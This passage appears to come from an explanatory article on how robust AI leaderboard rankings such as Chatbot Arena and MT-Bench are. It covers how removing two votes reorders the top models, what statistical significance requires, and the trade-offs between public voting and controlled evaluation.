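| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both previews of GPT-4. The second-place model had lost one vote to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

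A lead that depends on two votes mostly shows that the top two models were practically tied. In a contest between two models, a lead must be about 1.96 × √n votes to be statistically significant, or 470 votes for a dataset of this size. The threshold is lower on a leaderboard with many models, because each model has only some of the votes, but a lead that depends on two votes is still well within the noise. The published rank should therefore be a range. The two odd votes should stay in the data, because removing surprising results introduces bias.

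The percentages also make small datasets look more robust, because a lead that is just statistically significant is a larger share of a smaller total (3.4% of 3,355 votes, compared with 0.8% of 57,477). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did better because it has expert annotators and carefully written prompts. It also has only six models, and larger gaps between models are harder to overturn.

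### The case for broad public voting

Public voting has advantages that a small, controlled test can't easily match. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, since they know what they wanted and a hired annotator has to guess. Visitors also bring new questions every day in over 100 languages, which makes the test harder to prepare for. Singh and colleagues found that only about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

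A controlled test also uses an arbitrary mix of prompts. Cohere chose to make 300 of its roughly 800 prompts about code, and that choice affects the overall win rate just as the habits of Arena's visitors do. Arena has published many of its votes, along with the language and category of each prompt. Tang, Huang, Moondra and their colleagues used these data to find the problems described here, and anyone can use them to calculate a win rate for a different mix.

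An evaluator can also check whether a public win rate applies to their own users. In the first example, 385 comparisons on the software company's prompts would cost about $327 in wages and give an interval of about ±5 points. That would usually be enough to show that the win rate on those prompts is higher than the 51.4% from Arena's mix.
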